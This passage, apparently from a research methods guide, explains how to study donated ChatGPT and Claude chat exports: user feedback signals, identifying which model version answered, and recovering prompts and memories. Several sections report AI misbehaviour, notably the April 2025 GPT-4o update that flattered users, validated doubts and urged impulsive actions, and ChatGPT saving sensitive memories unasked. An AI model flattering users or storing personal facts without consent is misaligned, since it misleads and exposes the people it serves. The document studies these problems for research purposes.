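The record contains the system prompt, the conversation so far, the original reply, the regenerated reply and the user's verdict. Later descriptions of the export do not list the system prompt as readable text. The verdict field, `completion_comparison_rating`, has the value `new`, which presumably means that the user preferred the second reply. The label `inline_regen_feedback` suggests that the app asked for this verdict after a regeneration. The field for the placement of the new reply has the value `not-applicable`, so OpenAI may have used the same format for replies shown side by side.

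This file is more useful than the tree for studying dissatisfaction because it records which reply the user preferred, not only that they asked for a second one. Users can still judge hastily. In the sample, the verdict is timestamped about five seconds after the second reply finished loading, although the user may have read the reply as it appeared.

The file seems to have disappeared from later exports, but nobody has documented when. In early 2026, neither Portable AI Memory nor *ChatGPT Export Format* listed it. OpenAI's list for Edu workspaces doesn't mention it either, though the entry "account and conversation metadata" could cover it. Exports may also omit the file if the user has made no comparisons. Because the folder layout varies, a program should search every folder for a file with "comparison" in its name.

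It is also unclear what a current export records of a side-by-side choice. The rejected reply may remain in the tree as an alternative, where it looks like a regeneration, or it may be missing. If both replies are present and the path to `current_node` runs through one of them, the user probably chose that one, but a user who made no choice may have continued from whichever reply the app selected.

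### How often people react

Users rarely rate replies. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers had about 6,300 conversations, totalling about 36,000 turns, and rated around 200 turns, or 0.6%. If donors rated ChatGPT's replies equally often, someone with 1,000 replies would leave about six ratings. Nobody knows how similar the two groups are, but at anything near this rate, one person would leave too few ratings to study.

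Written reactions are more common. Nam and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify the sentiment of each user message after the first in a conversation, and found negative sentiment in about 7% of all turns and positive in about 1%. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports positive feedback in 1.25% of user messages, and explains that satisfied users often end the conversation.

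A broader definition gives a much higher rate. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled user messages in conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a dataset from a site where people compare chatbots. They counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased the request, pointed out an error or asked for missing information. Feedback, mostly negative, appeared in the second user message of 43 out of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 out of 34 WildChat conversations. Many of these messages are ordinary steps in a task. For example, a request to label an axis in a plot counts as negative feedback here, but Nam and colleagues would probably label it neutral.

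None of these studies reports how often users press the regenerate button. Nam and colleagues suggest that a high regeneration rate may be a sign of struggle, but they did not measure it. A researcher who finds a rate of 5% in donated histories therefore has no published figure to compare it with.

### How well reactions predict quality

The first difficulty is recognising dissatisfaction. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs could pick out user messages that followed an unsatisfying reply. It used 107 ChatGPT dialogues in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them, and 17.8% of the 824 user messages followed such a reply. The measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection 100%. The best program scored 33.2%. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when given only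 the user's message and no worked examples, and 19.9% when also given ChatGPT's reply.

Saito and colleagues trace part of this drop to changes of topic. In one example, a user received an explanation of a search function and then sent an unrelated line of code. GPT-5.1 mistook the change of topic for dissatisfaction. Edits that replace one question with another could mislead researchers in the same way.

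Some programs detected dissatisfaction better when they compared a message with the user's previous one. The score of one program, which looks for unusual messages, rose from 20.0% to 32.8%. The dissatisfied messages that the comparison helped identify were short, averaging 10.4 words, such as a one-word demand for a shorter text. However, the sample is small, and the scores varied between random splits of the data.

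Nam and colleagues had better results with open displays of sentiment. Two of them read 50 messages from each category in context, and their labels agreed with Gemini's in 75% of cases overall and 85% for negative messages. Sentiment was also significantly associated with thumbs ratings in the 32 turns that had both a clear sentiment and a rating. These results support using sentiment as a sign of the user's mood, but not of the reply's quality, since Nam and colleagues note that people can be annoyed by a correct answer and happy with one that is subtly wrong.

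Liu and colleagues' data allow a more direct test of quality. They had a stronger model re-answer questions from LMSYS, then compared the new replies with the old using a reward model, a program trained to predict which reply people prefer. If negative feedback marked bad replies, the stronger model should have beaten replies with negative feedback more often than randomly chosen ones. It won 86% of comparisons against replies with negative feedback and 88% against randomly chosen replies. The feedback therefore carried almost no information about quality as the reward model judged it.

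The test has two weaknesses. Old replies lost so often that there was little room for a difference, and the feedback labels came from GPT-4o-mini and were so poor that they would hide a real connection. On the conversations that Liu and colleagues had labelled themselves, the model detected only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of its detections were wrong.

How often people repeat a question depends on the task as well as the reply. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) analysed more than 84,000 donated ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money and health, and treated repeated prompts and requests for clarification as signs of difficulty. These were more common when people were researching, comparing or learning than when they were looking up a simple fact. If donors start to use ChatGPT for harder tasks, they may rephrase more often even if the replies stay the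 same. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of nearly 3,000 exchanges with an older virtual assistant, in which people restated requests that the assistant did not seem to have misunderstood.

Users' habits also change with experience. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, studied a year of ChatGPT histories from 36 undergraduates, with 10,536 messages in 1,631 chats. They describe rephrasing, adding context and starting over as skills that students learn by dealing with failed replies. An experienced user may therefore retry more often than a beginner who accepts the first answer, so a rising retry rate over a donor's first year could come from practice rather than growing dissatisfaction.

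### Why flattery can reduce complaints

These signals are especially risky in research on sycophancy, because flattery may please the users whose reactions the researcher is measuring. Suppose users regenerate 6% of ordinary replies but only 2% of flattering ones. If a model flatters in 20% of its replies, users regenerate 5.2% of all replies. If a new version flatters in 40%, the rate falls to 4.4%. A researcher who took regenerations as a sign of bad behaviour would report an improvement even though flattery had doubled. The same could have happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew because it was too flattering.

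Liu and colleagues found a related pattern, although they did not study flattery. The user prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In the examples they read, users tended to praise a model for complying with improper requests. Some LMSYS users were trying to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and praised it to encourage harmful answers. Training a model on this praise, or ranking models by it, would reward the behaviour that safety researchers want to find.

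The absence of these signals is just as ambiguous. A user who leaves after a flattering reply may have been satisfied or bored, or may have recognized the flattery and not bothered to object. Users rate well under 1% of replies, so almost every flattering reply will lack a thumbs-down, whatever the user thought of it.

A safer design measures flattery and reactions separately. Raters judge a random sample of replies, including those without any reaction, and do not see what the user did next. Any estimate of how often the model flatters has to come from these judgements alone. The researcher also compares how often the same user regenerated flattering and ordinary replies. If the user regenerated flattering replies less often, that is evidence that the user liked or at least tolerated them.

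## Working out which model answered

To claim that a new model flatters more than the old one, a researcher has to know which model wrote each reply. A ChatGPT export usually contains a short model name for a reply. But OpenAI can change a model without changing its name, and can pass a message to a model the user did not select. Claude exports have no documented model field, so the evidence of which model replied is indirect.

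### `model_slug` and `default_model_slug`

ChatGPT's format has two fields for the model, `model_slug` in a message's metadata and `default_model_slug` on the conversation. *Data Models* describes `default_model_slug` as the model used and gives `gpt-4o`, `auto` and null as examples. None of OpenAI's help pages on the export explains either field.

The value `auto` is the best clue to what the conversation's field means, because it is a setting that lets ChatGPT choose a model rather than the name of a model. The field therefore seems to hold what the user or the app selected for the conversation, while `model_slug` seems to hold the model that answered a particular message. The two can differ even when ChatGPT isn't choosing the model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), people on paid plans have been able since June 2026 to hold down the send button in the mobile apps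 and pick a model for one message without changing their default.

This reading is plausible but unproven. In the 2024 record in *Questions about the JSON structures in the exported conversations.json*, both fields are in the metadata of the same message and have the value `gpt-4o`, which fits other readings equally well. The message comes from the image generator DALL-E, but its slug is that of the chat model, which did not make the image. This is another reason to count only final answers.

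A null value is harder to interpret, because the user may never have selected a model or the conversation may be older than the field. Replacing null with that month's default model would record a guess as if it were data.

Researchers can check existing archives for signs that `model_slug` records the model that replied rather than the one the user selected. GPT-5.3 Instant Mini never appeared in ChatGPT's model picker, and users reached it only after hitting a usage limit. If a reply has that model's slug, the field must hold the model that answered, at least in such cases. Conversely, OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT on 12 June 2026, so a GPT-5.2 slug on a reply from July would mean the field had kept an old selection.

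### Updates under an unchanged name

OpenAI often updates a model and keeps its name. The release notes, as of 10 September 2026, include these cases:

| Date | Model | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | GPT-4o | Follows instructions better, uses fewer emojis |
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o | Saves memories differently, is more proactive; withdrawn within days |
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer default personality |
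| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Responds better to signs of distress |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, through a new system prompt |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "If you want…" |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer long or bullet-heavy replies |
| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Adapts more when users push back |
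| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More reliable facts, more focused answers |

Three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant were in use within about seven weeks of it becoming the default on 5 May 2026. Many of the changes between versions concern behaviour that researchers want to measure. For example, a study of how often ChatGPT gives in to objections could find a rise after 24 June, while GPT-5.5 Instant was still in use.

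The release notes do not give slugs, so they don't show whether an update received its own. Most probably did not. The list that Amani and colleagues compiled from several years of donated histories has only twelve ChatGPT slugs, too few to cover many separate versions of each model. Developers face a similar problem with the API name `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which OpenAI pointed to a new snapshot in March 2025.

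The entry for 22 January 2026 is unusual because its title mentions the system prompt. The weights may have stayed the same that day, so even an exact record of the snapshot might not show the change.

### When a different model answers

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as a system that switches between models automatically, and five days later let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". OpenAI removed automatic switching for Free and Go users on 11 December 2025. Plus and Pro users still had it in June 2026, as a setting that lets "Instant" pass harder questions to the "Medium" reasoning level.

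A router selects a model based on the content of the message, so replies from different models are hard to compare. A reasoning model that receives the hardest questions may make more errors than a fast model, even if it would be more accurate on the same questions.

Conversations about distress have followed a separate rule. By 3 October 2025, OpenAI's router was sending sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models. That day OpenAI announced that it would send them to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead if the user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore write about suicidal thoughts and get a reply from GPT-5 Instant. This could make GPT-4o look safer than it is, whether the slug records the user's choice or the model that replied. In the first case, a researcher would attribute GPT-5 Instant's reply to GPT-4o, and in the second,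 the sample of GPT-4o replies would lack many of the most dangerous moments.

Usage limits also change which model answers. From 14 May 2025, GPT-4.1 mini answered free users who had used up their GPT-4o allowance. From August 2025, Plus users moved to GPT-5 Thinking mini after 3,000 messages a week with GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI added three more fallback models in 2026: GPT-5.4 mini on 18 March, GPT-5.3 Instant Mini on 9 April and GPT-5.5 Instant Mini on 6 July. Users could not select any of these three in the picker. People are most likely to reach a limit after heavy use, so a decline in quality towards the end of a long conversation may come from a switch to a smaller model rather than from the conversation's length.

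The redirection of distressed users is the clearest documented case of a safeguard changing which model answers. A newer safeguard, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, can instead pause or stop a conversation so that the user can review it. The announcement doesn't mention a replacement model.

Some replies may not come from a single model. Since 9 September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions, while a separate voice model speaks to the user. "Fast answers", introduced on 22 April 2026, covers common questions for which ChatGPT already has an answer "ready". That wording suggests the answers are stored text, and it is unclear which slug they receive.

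### Retired models and reasoning effort

OpenAI generally keeps a model in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing its successor. When it retires the model, users can continue their old conversations, but a different model answers. Conversations with GPT-5.1 moved to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro on 11 March 2026. Those with GPT-5.2 moved to the corresponding GPT-5.5 models on 12 June, and those with GPT-4.5 could continue with GPT-5.5 from 26 June. Nobody has documented whether the export keeps the old `default_model_slug` after the switch or replaces it.

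When a model is retired in the middle of a conversation, the replies before and after the change are a poor basis for comparing the two models, because the new model receives the old one's replies as input and may continue in their style. If the old model called the user a genius for months, the new model's first replies do not show how it would respond without that history.

Reasoning models raise a further problem because the same model can spend more or less time on a question. On 17 September 2025, OpenAI gave paying users a choice of thinking time and made "Standard" the default. Plus users had previously been on the setting it now called "Extended". On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking and, by mistake, Extended as well. It shortened Standard again on 3 February and restored Extended the next day. No description of the export format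 lists a field for the setting. The time in a `reasoning_recap` message gives a rough idea of the effort, but it also depends on how hard the question was.

OpenAI's entry about these changes is dated 4 February, 25 days after the first of them. A researcher who checked the release notes in late January would have concluded that nothing had changed, so the notes are worth checking again before publication.

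### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known change to a model that kept its name lasted only a few days. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Its release note listed better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), OpenAI wanted a more intuitive default personality, but users found that ChatGPT now praised almost any idea. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

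OpenAI's offline evaluations before the release missed the problem, and its testers had no explicit instructions to look for sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users in A/B tests had liked it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds that thumbs-up ratings had too much influence in training.

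OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that all free users were back on the earlier version and that he hoped to finish the paid accounts later that day, as Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports. The release notes list the reversal under 29 April but give no time. OpenAI was also scheduled to retire GPT-4 on 30 April and replace it with GPT-4o, so some users changed models just as the withdrawal was ending.

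An export would probably label replies from before, during and after the episode with the same slug, `gpt-4o`. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch in May 2024, so the slug may well cover half a dozen versions. A researcher therefore can't tell from the slug whether a reply came from the withdrawn version.

The dates are more useful. A reply from 26 or 27 April very probably came from the new version, because OpenAI had released it and had not yet begun to withdraw it. A reply from 28 or 29 April could have come from either version. The donor's plan matters here, because free accounts returned to the old version first. Replies from early April and from May can serve as a comparison, though they may not come from identical systems. According to Neowin, OpenAI also planned to change its system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

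The new timing for saving memories might also show up as a change in how often messages to the `bio` tool appear. One archive is unlikely to show this, because the donors in Dash and colleagues' study had only about 26 memory updates each over their whole histories, so a typical donor would have had few or none in those four days. Data from many donors might show a shift across the product as a whole, but it would not identify the version behind any one reply.

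### A/B tests and the settings file

The April episode also shows that a release date may not apply to every user. Some users had the new version before 25 April because they were in an A/B test, so their exports would show a change in behaviour before that date.

OpenAI says it runs experiments but gives few details about who is in them. In February 2026 it said that changes in thinking time came from "ongoing experiments" to balance quality and speed. It tested memory on a small portion of Free and Plus users in February 2024, and advertisements on a subset of Free and Go users in the United States from February 2026.

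No published description of the export lists a field for a user's experiment groups, and OpenAI does not explain the omission. Because group assignments are linked to an account, a donor could try asking for them in a separate access request under the GDPR, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI would have to provide them.

*ChatGPT Export Format* describes the contents of `user_settings.json` as feature flags, model preferences and onboarding state, but its sample contains only ordinary preferences and the last model used on each platform, with no experiment group. The values can also be old. The sample lists `gpt-4o-mini` as the last model used in the iPhone app, although the documentation dates from early 2026 and OpenAI had replaced that model in the picker in May 2025.

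Real files may contain more flags than the sample. If several donors export their data on the same day, a researcher can look for unfamiliar keys whose values differ between accounts with the same plan and country. Such a key might be an experiment flag, but it would not show when the donor joined or left the experiment.

If OpenAI assigned users to tests at random, the tests mostly add noise to an average over hundreds of donors. In a single archive, they are a serious alternative explanation for a sudden change in ChatGPT's tone, since the user could have entered or left a test.

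### How exact is "the exact ChatGPT model"?

Moore and colleagues used ten logs in ChatGPT's JSON format in their study of delusional conversations, and write that this format gave them "the exact ChatGPT model (e.g., gpt-5)". The format is better than a PDF without any model name, but the label `gpt-5` doesn't identify an exact model. GPT-5 began as a system that switched between models, and OpenAI changed its personality eight days later. The label also doesn't show how much reasoning the model used.

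The same problem affects their main label. Among messages with a model name, 81.0% had `gpt-4o` and 11.8% had `gpt-5`. Each of the ten JSON logs spans 346 to 1,006 days, so the `gpt-4o` label probably covers several versions of GPT-4o, possibly including the one from April 2025. Redirection of sensitive messages is a particular concern in this sample because many participants were in distress. If `model_slug` records the model the user chose, some replies labelled `gpt-4o` from the autumn of 2025 may have come from GPT-5 Instant.

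The paper's text reports that the team could not estimate the model for nine participants, but the table of participants leaves it blank for only eight. The table lists a most frequent model for one HTML log, which may explain the difference.

None of this weakens the study's conclusions much. The results describe what chatbots did in these conversations, and the team found too little data to conclude anything about differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5. It would matter more if someone reused the labels to rank the two models.

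### Indirect evidence for Claude

For Claude, a researcher can only narrow down the possible models.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the reply | Rules out models that Anthropic released later | Several models are usually available at once |
| History of default models | The likeliest model for someone who never changed the setting | The archive does not show whether they changed it |
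| The user's plan | Which models the user could select | No known field in the archive gives the plan, and people change plans |
| The user's recollection | Whether they usually switched models | People forget dates and may not notice an automatic switch |
| The model that the website stores for the chat | The model of a recent chat | Anthropic moves old chats to a new model when it retires the old one |

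The date is the most reliable of these because it comes from the file, but it is better for ruling models out than for identifying the one that answered. The history of defaults can narrow the choice to one likely model if the donor never changed the setting, but that depends on the donor remembering correctly. Asking "Did you ever change the model, and for what kind of task?" is better than asking "Which model did you use last March?" Someone who chose a stronger model only for programming probably used the default for personal advice.

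Some donors have better records, such as receipts that can date a change of plan or old screenshots that may show the model's name. For future chats, donors can write down the model at the start of each conversation or install a browser extension such as agoramachina's, which saves the model names. No comparable method can recover the names for older chats.

### Why the model's own answer does not settle it

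OpenAI stated in October 2025 that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active when they asked, but a chatbot's answer can be wrong because a language model produces its name in the same way as any other text. If the system prompt includes the name, the answer will usually match the prompt. Otherwise the model may give a name from its training data, which contains many texts about older models, or one that the user has suggested.

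Even when a model names itself correctly, the name applies only to the message that contains it. A router might send a difficult medical question to a reasoning model and the short follow-up "Which model are you?" to a fast one. The fast model would then name itself correctly, but the reasoning model wrote the medical advice. The name also does not identify the version, since GPT-4o could have called itself GPT-4o on both 20 and 27 April 2025, although the version changed between those dates.

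Asking today which model wrote a reply last year is even less reliable, because a newer model may have taken over the conversation. Old answers about the model's name are mainly useful for finding replies that need a closer look, such as one where ChatGPT called itself GPT-5 but the slug is `gpt-4o`.

### A release table and three grades

A dated list of changes lets researchers treat every reply by the same rules:

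1. Save a copy of the provider's release notes. For each launch, update, change of default, routing change and retirement, enter the date, the affected plans and the length of the rollout in a table.
2. Look for slugs of fallback models and of retired models in the archive, as described above, to find out whether `model_slug` follows the model that replied.
3. Take the slug and the `create_time` of each final answer, and find the entries that applied to the donor's plan on that day. `user.json` gives only the subscription at the time of the export, but the billing records in some archives may date an upgrade.
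4. Give the reply one of three grades: "exact", "one of several" or "unknown".
5. Mark the days around each change, and leave them out of comparisons between versions.

"Exact" means that the slug and the date fit only one documented version, and that step 2 gave reason to trust the slug. It can't rule out an unannounced update or an A/B test. "One of several" means that the researcher can list the candidates, and the list belongs in the dataset. Everything else is "unknown". Here are five invented replies from different donors:

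| Date | `model_slug` | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2025 | `gpt-4o` | Exact | Two weeks after one update and two weeks before the next |
| 28 April 2025 | `gpt-4o` | One of several | The withdrawal was under way |
| 20 September 2025 | Missing; the conversation has `auto` | One of several | A fast, reasoning or fallback model of the GPT-5 family |
| 18 May 2026 | The slug of GPT-5.5 Instant | Exact | After the launch on 5 May and before the update on 28 May |
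| 1 July 2026 | `gpt-5-2-thinking` | Unknown | OpenAI had already retired this model, so the slug cannot be right |

The last case also casts doubt on the other slugs in that donor's archive. If a slug still appears after its model was retired, other slugs may also record the model the user selected rather than the one that answered, so replies graded "exact" from periods with routing or fallback should move down to "one of several". Claude replies will rarely qualify for a grade above "one of several".

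No single exclusion period suits every model change. The release notes give dates but no time zone, so the researcher should leave out at least one day before the change. Rollouts often take longer than a day. GPT-5 reached users "slowly", and GPT-5.1 went to paying users before free ones. Leaving out the seven days after a change is a reasonable start, and the researcher can repeat the analysis with fourteen to check whether the results differ.

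A fixed rule would fail for April 2025, because leaving out a week after 25 April would remove the whole period when the withdrawn version was in use. A study of that version should keep 26 and 27 April, leave out 25, 28 and 29 April, and take its comparison replies from at least several days earlier and later. The earlier replies may still include a few to users who were already testing the update.

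Researchers should publish each month's share of replies in each grade alongside their results. If 80% of replies are "exact" before a launch and only 30% after it, an analysis of only the exact replies may compare different kinds of users, because the later group leaves out people who let ChatGPT choose the model. Mislabelled replies can also hide a real difference between models or create a false one.

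## Recovering the instructions and memories the model was given

A researcher who knows which model wrote a reply still needs to know what text the model received. The exports contain only part of this text, often in its latest version rather than the one used at the time. A ChatGPT archive can show when ChatGPT saved a fact about the user, but no published list of the archive's files includes one with everything ChatGPT remembered.

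### What each export keeps

In this table, "as of the chat" means the export holds the text from the time of the conversation, and "as of the export" means it holds only the latest version.

| Text the model can receive | ChatGPT export | Claude export |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's system prompt | Absent | Absent, but Anthropic publishes part of it |
| Custom instructions for all chats | Sometimes in a hidden message, probably as of the chat | No documented field |
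| Project instructions | No documented field | One text per project, as of the export |
| Custom-GPT instructions | No documented field | Not applicable |
| Saved memories | Individual saves, as of the chat; possibly absent since 2026 | The stored text, as of the export |
| Material from past chats | No documented trace | A tool call for each search, as of the chat |
| Connected apps and files | No documented trace | Tool calls, if Claude used a tool |

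Instructions and memories recorded as of the export date are weak evidence of what the model was given in older chats. For example, if a project in a November archive has the instruction "Be encouraging", Claude may or may not have received it in May. If the donor also exported their data in April and the instruction was the same then, it probably applied in May too.

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions. Often that person isn't the donor, so the donor can't look up the instructions. ChatGPT exports from 2024 and 2025 had a `gizmo_id` conversation field that identified the custom GPT, so researchers can at least analyse these chats separately.

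According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of 29 October 2026, ChatGPT can also draw on the user's stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, and may use remembered details to word a web search. Search queries in the export can therefore contain indirect traces of memory. If a user asks for "somewhere nice for dinner" and the exported query is "vegan restaurants Porto", the diet and the city must have come from outside that message. If neither appears earlier in the chat, memory is a likely source.

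### Hidden messages in a ChatGPT file

The node after the root often has the role `system` and empty text, as in the Lisbon example. The export leaves out the system prompt in these cases, so the empty text doesn't show that ChatGPT had none. If a system node does contain text, researchers should read it before treating it as the prompt, because it may be a fragment or a notice that the original is no longer available.

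Custom instructions are a user's standing requests, such as "Keep answers short". In exports from 2024 and 2025, ChatGPT typically stored them in a hidden message with the content type `user_editable_context`. The `user_profile` field held what users had written about themselves, and `user_instructions` held how they wanted ChatGPT to respond. OpenAI does not document this message. Its position in the conversation suggests that the text dates from the chat, but the export process could also insert the user's current instructions.

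A researcher can use two code words to test whether the export keeps old custom instructions. The researcher puts the first word in the custom instructions, starts a chat, replaces the first word with the second in the instructions, and sends another message in the same chat, without typing either word there. The researcher then exports the data and searches the whole conversation file for both words. If only the second appears, the export replaces old instructions with new ones, and the hidden message can't show what ChatGPT received a year ago. If neither appears, the export no longer includes custom instructions.

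Researchers have to rely on leaked copies of the system prompt. Dash and colleagues, whose study of ChatGPT's memory appears below, used a leaked GPT-5 prompt as a source for OpenAI's rules on what ChatGPT may save. Under these rules, ChatGPT should not save sensitive or short-lived facts unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues found sensitive facts in memory and describe this as a gap between policy and practice. But ChatGPT has had saved memories since April 2024, and GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so some of the memories may be older than the leaked rules. A leaked prompt also shows only what one account received on one day.

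### Matching Anthropic's published prompts to a chat

Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps, grouped by model and with a date for each version. Since the export does not name the model, a reply usually matches more than one of them:

1. Take the date of the reply from the message's own `created_at`.
2. List the models that the donor could have used on that date.
3. For each model, take the latest prompt dated on or before the reply.
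4. Compare these prompts on the point that matters to the study.

Suppose a reply from 2 May opens with "What a brilliant question!" The export doesn't name the model, and the donor could have used either of two. The first has prompts dated 3 March and 20 May, so the March version applies, and it tells Claude not to open with praise. The second has one prompt, dated 8 April, without such an instruction. The researcher therefore has to report two possibilities: the model ignored its instructions, or it had no instruction about praise. If both prompts had banned opening praise, the researcher could have concluded that the model ignored its instructions without knowing which model it was.

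The published text leaves out instructions for tools such as web search. The search experiment by Amani and colleagues showed that these instructions can change a model's behaviour. The match also doesn't reveal A/B tests or the donor's own instructions and memories.

The published prompts are more useful for ruling out a cause. If Claude becomes more flattering in June and the published prompt for the donor's model is the same in May and July, a change in that text did not cause the difference, though a change in the unpublished parts could have.

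### Stored memories and retrieval from past chats

Both products have two kinds of memory. With stored memory, the service writes down facts about the user and gives them to the model in later chats. With retrieval, it searches old chats when a new message makes them relevant. For example, it might find a chat from March in which the user mentioned liking a hotel.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a background process, in use since April 2025, that reads a user's chat history and composes memories from it. Before then, ChatGPT saved memories only during a chat. In June 2026, OpenAI began to roll out a stronger version of the process as ChatGPT's main form of memory, starting with Plus and Pro users in the United States. This version updates memories as time passes, so a trip planned for July is later recorded as a trip taken in July.

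| Product and period | How memory works | Trace in the export |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, from April 2024 | Saves facts during chats | A `bio` message for each save |
| ChatGPT, from April 2025 | Also composes memories in the background | None documented for the background text |
| ChatGPT, from June 2026 | Relies mainly on the background text | Possibly none |
| Claude, from August 2025 | Searches past chats | A tool call for each search |
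| Claude, from September 2025 | Also keeps a summary, rebuilt every 24 hours | The latest summary |
| Claude, from mid-2026 | Writes short topic files during chats instead | The latest files, with the time each last changed |

Memory can't explain a reply written before the donor had the feature, so the rollout dates matter. BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations* reported in August 2025 that Claude could search past chats. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* announced stored memory for Team and Enterprise plans that September. Pro and Max subscribers began to receive it in October 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features*, and free users in March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users*.

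Topic files reached individual plans first. A July 2026 version of MemoryPlugin's *How Claude Remembers You Now* says larger accounts had yet to receive them. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* says that by 28 October, only a small number of Team and Enterprise organisations still had the older summary.

The settings can also change what the model received without leaving a documented trace:

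- Claude's projects had separate memories at the end of August 2026. By 23 November, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains, a chat in a project could also use the user's general memory, unless the user had turned this off.
- By the same date, users could turn off Claude's memory for a single chat before sending the first message. The website then shows a crossed-out icon next to the title, so a donor can check this for individual chats.
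- Claude's topic files leave out subjects such as health, religion and politics unless the user opts in.
- Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not stop what OpenAI calls limited safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations. In a study of people in distress, a donor's statement that memory was off does not rule out that earlier chats influenced a reply.

### Does a Claude export include memory?

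Sources disagree on whether Claude's export includes memories, but the best evidence is that it does. In February 2026, the `memories.json` that Portable AI Memory examined had two main fields: `conversations_memory`, which held the older summary as one block of text, and `project_memories`, which held a text for each project, with sections such as "Purpose" and "Key learnings". Anthropic has stated since at least 31 August 2026 that exports include all memory data.

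The new system changed what `memories.json` contains. As of 25 November 2026, according to MemoryPlugin, it can contain text files with paths such as `/profile.md` and `/preferences.md`, each with the time it was last updated. If the archive comes in several ZIPs, `memories.json` is in the first.

The contrary claims have weaker support. MemoryPlugin made the denial on its converter page in July 2026 and repeated it in August in *How to Copy an Entire Claude Conversation (and Use It Later)*, but its own November page contradicts both. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found no memory field when they exported their own Claude data, but they do not report whether the account had memory turned on or any stored memories.

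These denials date from the months when Anthropic was moving accounts to the new system or had just finished, so some archives from that time may have lacked the new files.

| Date of the archive | What to expect in `memories.json` |
|---|---|
| February to June 2026 | One summary, plus a text for each project |
| July to September 2026 | Uncertain: the summary, topic files or nothing |
| October and November 2026 | Topic files with times, sometimes with the older summary; only the summary in a few organisations |

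Confusingly, Anthropic also uses the word "export" for copying memory without the archive. Its instructions are to open the memory in the settings or ask Claude to write it out word for word. The settings page is the better source for research, because Claude could omit or reword something, and asking it adds another chat to the donor's history.

The older system also wrote a summary of each chat, and in August 2026 Anthropic listed these summaries as part of the export for Enterprise accounts. The `summary` field of a conversation may be meant to hold them. A summary of one chat is easier to date than a text that combines months of chats.

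### How Dash and colleagues rebuilt 2,050 memories

OpenAI wrote in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". In the export, however, the `bio` messages provide that link. Dash and colleagues used them to recover what ChatGPT had saved about 80 donors:

1. They searched for messages from the `bio` tool with the text "model set context updated", which confirms a change to memory.
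2. From each confirmation, they followed the `parent` field back to the ChatGPT message that had called the tool. The text of that message is the memory.
3. They went back further to the nearest user message, which they treated as the trigger.

This produced 2,050 memories from 1,058 conversations. They belonged to 65 of the donors, and the other 15 had none.

The team then searched the triggering messages for requests, using words such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". Only 84 of the 2,050 messages contained one, so ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memories without a detected request. OpenAI's documentation has been inconsistent about whether ChatGPT saves memories only when asked. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, while *Memory in ChatGPT* also includes details that ChatGPT saves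 by itself.

The paper's listed keywords are all English, although 30 of the 65 donors mainly used other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. Language probably explains little of the result, because Zaman and Hoque found nearly the same share with a broader search. They examined 7,051 `bio` entries from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their search included phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for spelling mistakes, and detected no request for 95.36% of the entries. Both searches would miss a request without a keyword, such as "From now on, call me Sam", or one that the user made a few messages earlier.

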